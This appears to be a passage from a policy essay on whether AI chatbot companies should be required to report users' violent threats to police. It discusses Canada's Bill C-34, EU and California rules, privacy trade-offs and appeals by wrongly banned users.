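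In practice, a company has its own reasons to search, because it wants to keep its service usable, avoid scandals and enforce its rules. The duty to report child abuse material hasn't stopped Meta from finding and reporting it on public Facebook pages. But child abuse material is an unusually easy case, because almost no customer objects to the search and deciding whether to report is seldom difficult. Companies may be less willing to search for violent intentions, because most reports would be about innocent people and each decision not to report could be challenged in court.

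A law could reduce this problem by protecting companies that look for misuse. For example, it could shield a provider from liability for deciding whether to report a user, if trained reviewers made the decision in good faith under a published standard. Victims' families would have reason to object, because such a shield might have blocked their suits against OpenAI.

### Canada's Bill C-34

When the shooting happened, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services.

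The text published by the Parliament of Canada directs the Commission to write guidelines on when a service "should" notify the RCMP, but doesn't make reports to the police compulsory. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's in 2025, because it requires only suspicion of a risk and doesn't mention imminence. The June 2025 account would very likely have met it, and so would a great many others.

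Each chatbot company would also have to submit a safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and gives the number of times it did so. The company would publish most of the plan, leaving out the circumstances of the reports and anything that could harm an investigation, so outsiders could compare companies' standards for the first time. But the bill doesn't require companies to disclose how many cases their reviewers considered and decided not to report, which is the number needed to judge how a threshold works.

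Like the American law on child abuse material, the bill states that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content. But under another section, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. To do this, the chatbot or a classifier must check every conversation for such intentions. A company could still avoid learning about any particular user if the software interrupted the conversation without storing the result or showing it to an employee.

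The bill would let a company's employees complain to the Commission in confidence about how the company carries out its duties. But the bill creates no duty to report threats, so this might not help a reviewer whose managers refused to call the police.

Sharma said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Most of the argument has been about a different part of the bill, which would bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The Commission doesn't exist yet, and the government expects it to need 12 to 18 months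 or more to start work, according to an opposition member cited in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

### Rules in the European Union and California

The European Union already imposes a duty closer to what the province wants. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Under Article 8, companies have no general obligation to monitor what they store. The drafters had websites and social networks in mind, and it is less clear how far the duty covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

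AI laws mostly require reports about models, not users. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to regulators. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. SB 53, a narrower California law passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. None of these provisions would clearly have applied to a user who wrote about gun violence and had not yet hurt anyone.

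### Arguments for and against a duty

The best argument for a duty to report is that a ban protects the company's service but not the people in danger. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and other banned users can move to another company's model. A ban may increase the danger, because the provider can no longer monitor the person it has just decided is dangerous. Unless the provider tells someone, other organisations may not know there is reason to worry.

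A legal duty would also let a legislature, rather than company executives, choose the threshold. OpenAI had written the standard it applied in June 2025 and could change it by itself. A company's interests differ from the public's because reports to the police may frighten its customers, while a missed attack mostly harms other people, though the company could lose money if victims win in court. A rule that applied to every company would remove the commercial advantage of never reporting users to the police.

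But a duty to report would turn a service people confide in into a source of information for the police. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece published by a Canadian civil-liberties group, warns that users will censor themselves and that the police may review their conversations. People with violent thoughts who want help would have good reason to stay silent, as would anyone planning an attack. If the duty were widely known, the same classifiers could therefore catch fewer attackers than they do now, and chatbots could have fewer chances to direct troubled people to a crisis line.

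A company that faces a penalty for missed reports but none for mistaken ones will also report too much. De Mello Barreto similarly argues that under the present system, companies unsure of the law may give governments more than the law requires. Once a reporting system exists, legislatures can also expand what companies must report. A company that reports suspected killers to the RCMP will find it harder to refuse a government that wants the names of suspected protesters.

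Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the main rights involved. Under that protection, a law that authorises a search may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. A narrow duty to report could probably meet this standard. It would apply only after trained people had read a conversation and concluded that someone's life was at risk. The company would send the police that conversation, not the whole account, and the police could not use it for lesser offences.

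Such a duty answers the objection about mass surveillance fairly well, because the company already reads these conversations to decide on bans. It does less about self-censorship, since users will hear that the company reports people and may not hear about the limits. Companies could also still stop looking. I think the narrow duty is better than leaving the decision entirely to the companies, provided they have to publish how many cases they reviewed, how many they reported, and how many of those the police found worth pursuing. The last figure is needed to judge whether the threshold is roughly right.

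### Appeals by people wrongly banned

OpenAI says that people can appeal its enforcement decisions and that it reviews those appeals "to confirm the outcome". It doesn't say how many people appeal, how many succeed or how long they wait. Even those figures wouldn't reliably show how many decisions were wrong. A low success rate could mean that most bans were right, or that reviewers rarely changed their minds. The number of appeals is also unreliable, because some wrongly banned users switch to a competitor instead of appealing, and some rightly banned users appeal.

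An appeal works best when the user can tell the reviewers something they didn't know. A crime writer can send in a published novel, and a security tester can show a contract. Someone banned for describing violent fantasies may have nothing to offer except an assurance that they didn't mean it, which a dangerous person would give too. The user also needs to know what they are accused of, but a provider may keep that vague to avoid revealing its thresholds to attackers.

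Bill C-34 would do little for these users. When a social media company removes a post as suspected child abuse or non-consensual intimate images, the bill gives the person who posted it a right to have the decision reconsidered. Its sections on chatbots give banned users no such right. They only require the company to have a contact person who would hear concerns about harmful content and the company's safety measures.

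A mistaken report to the police is harder to contest than a mistaken ban, because a banned user finds out at their next login, while a reported user may not find out until an officer calls, if at all. The bill forbids social media companies from mentioning police reports when they tell users how they handled flagged content. That makes sense during an investigation, since a warning could help a real attacker. But if the police find nothing, the company could tell the user and let them ask for a correction to its records, so that the old mistake doesn't count against them the next time a classifier flags their account.
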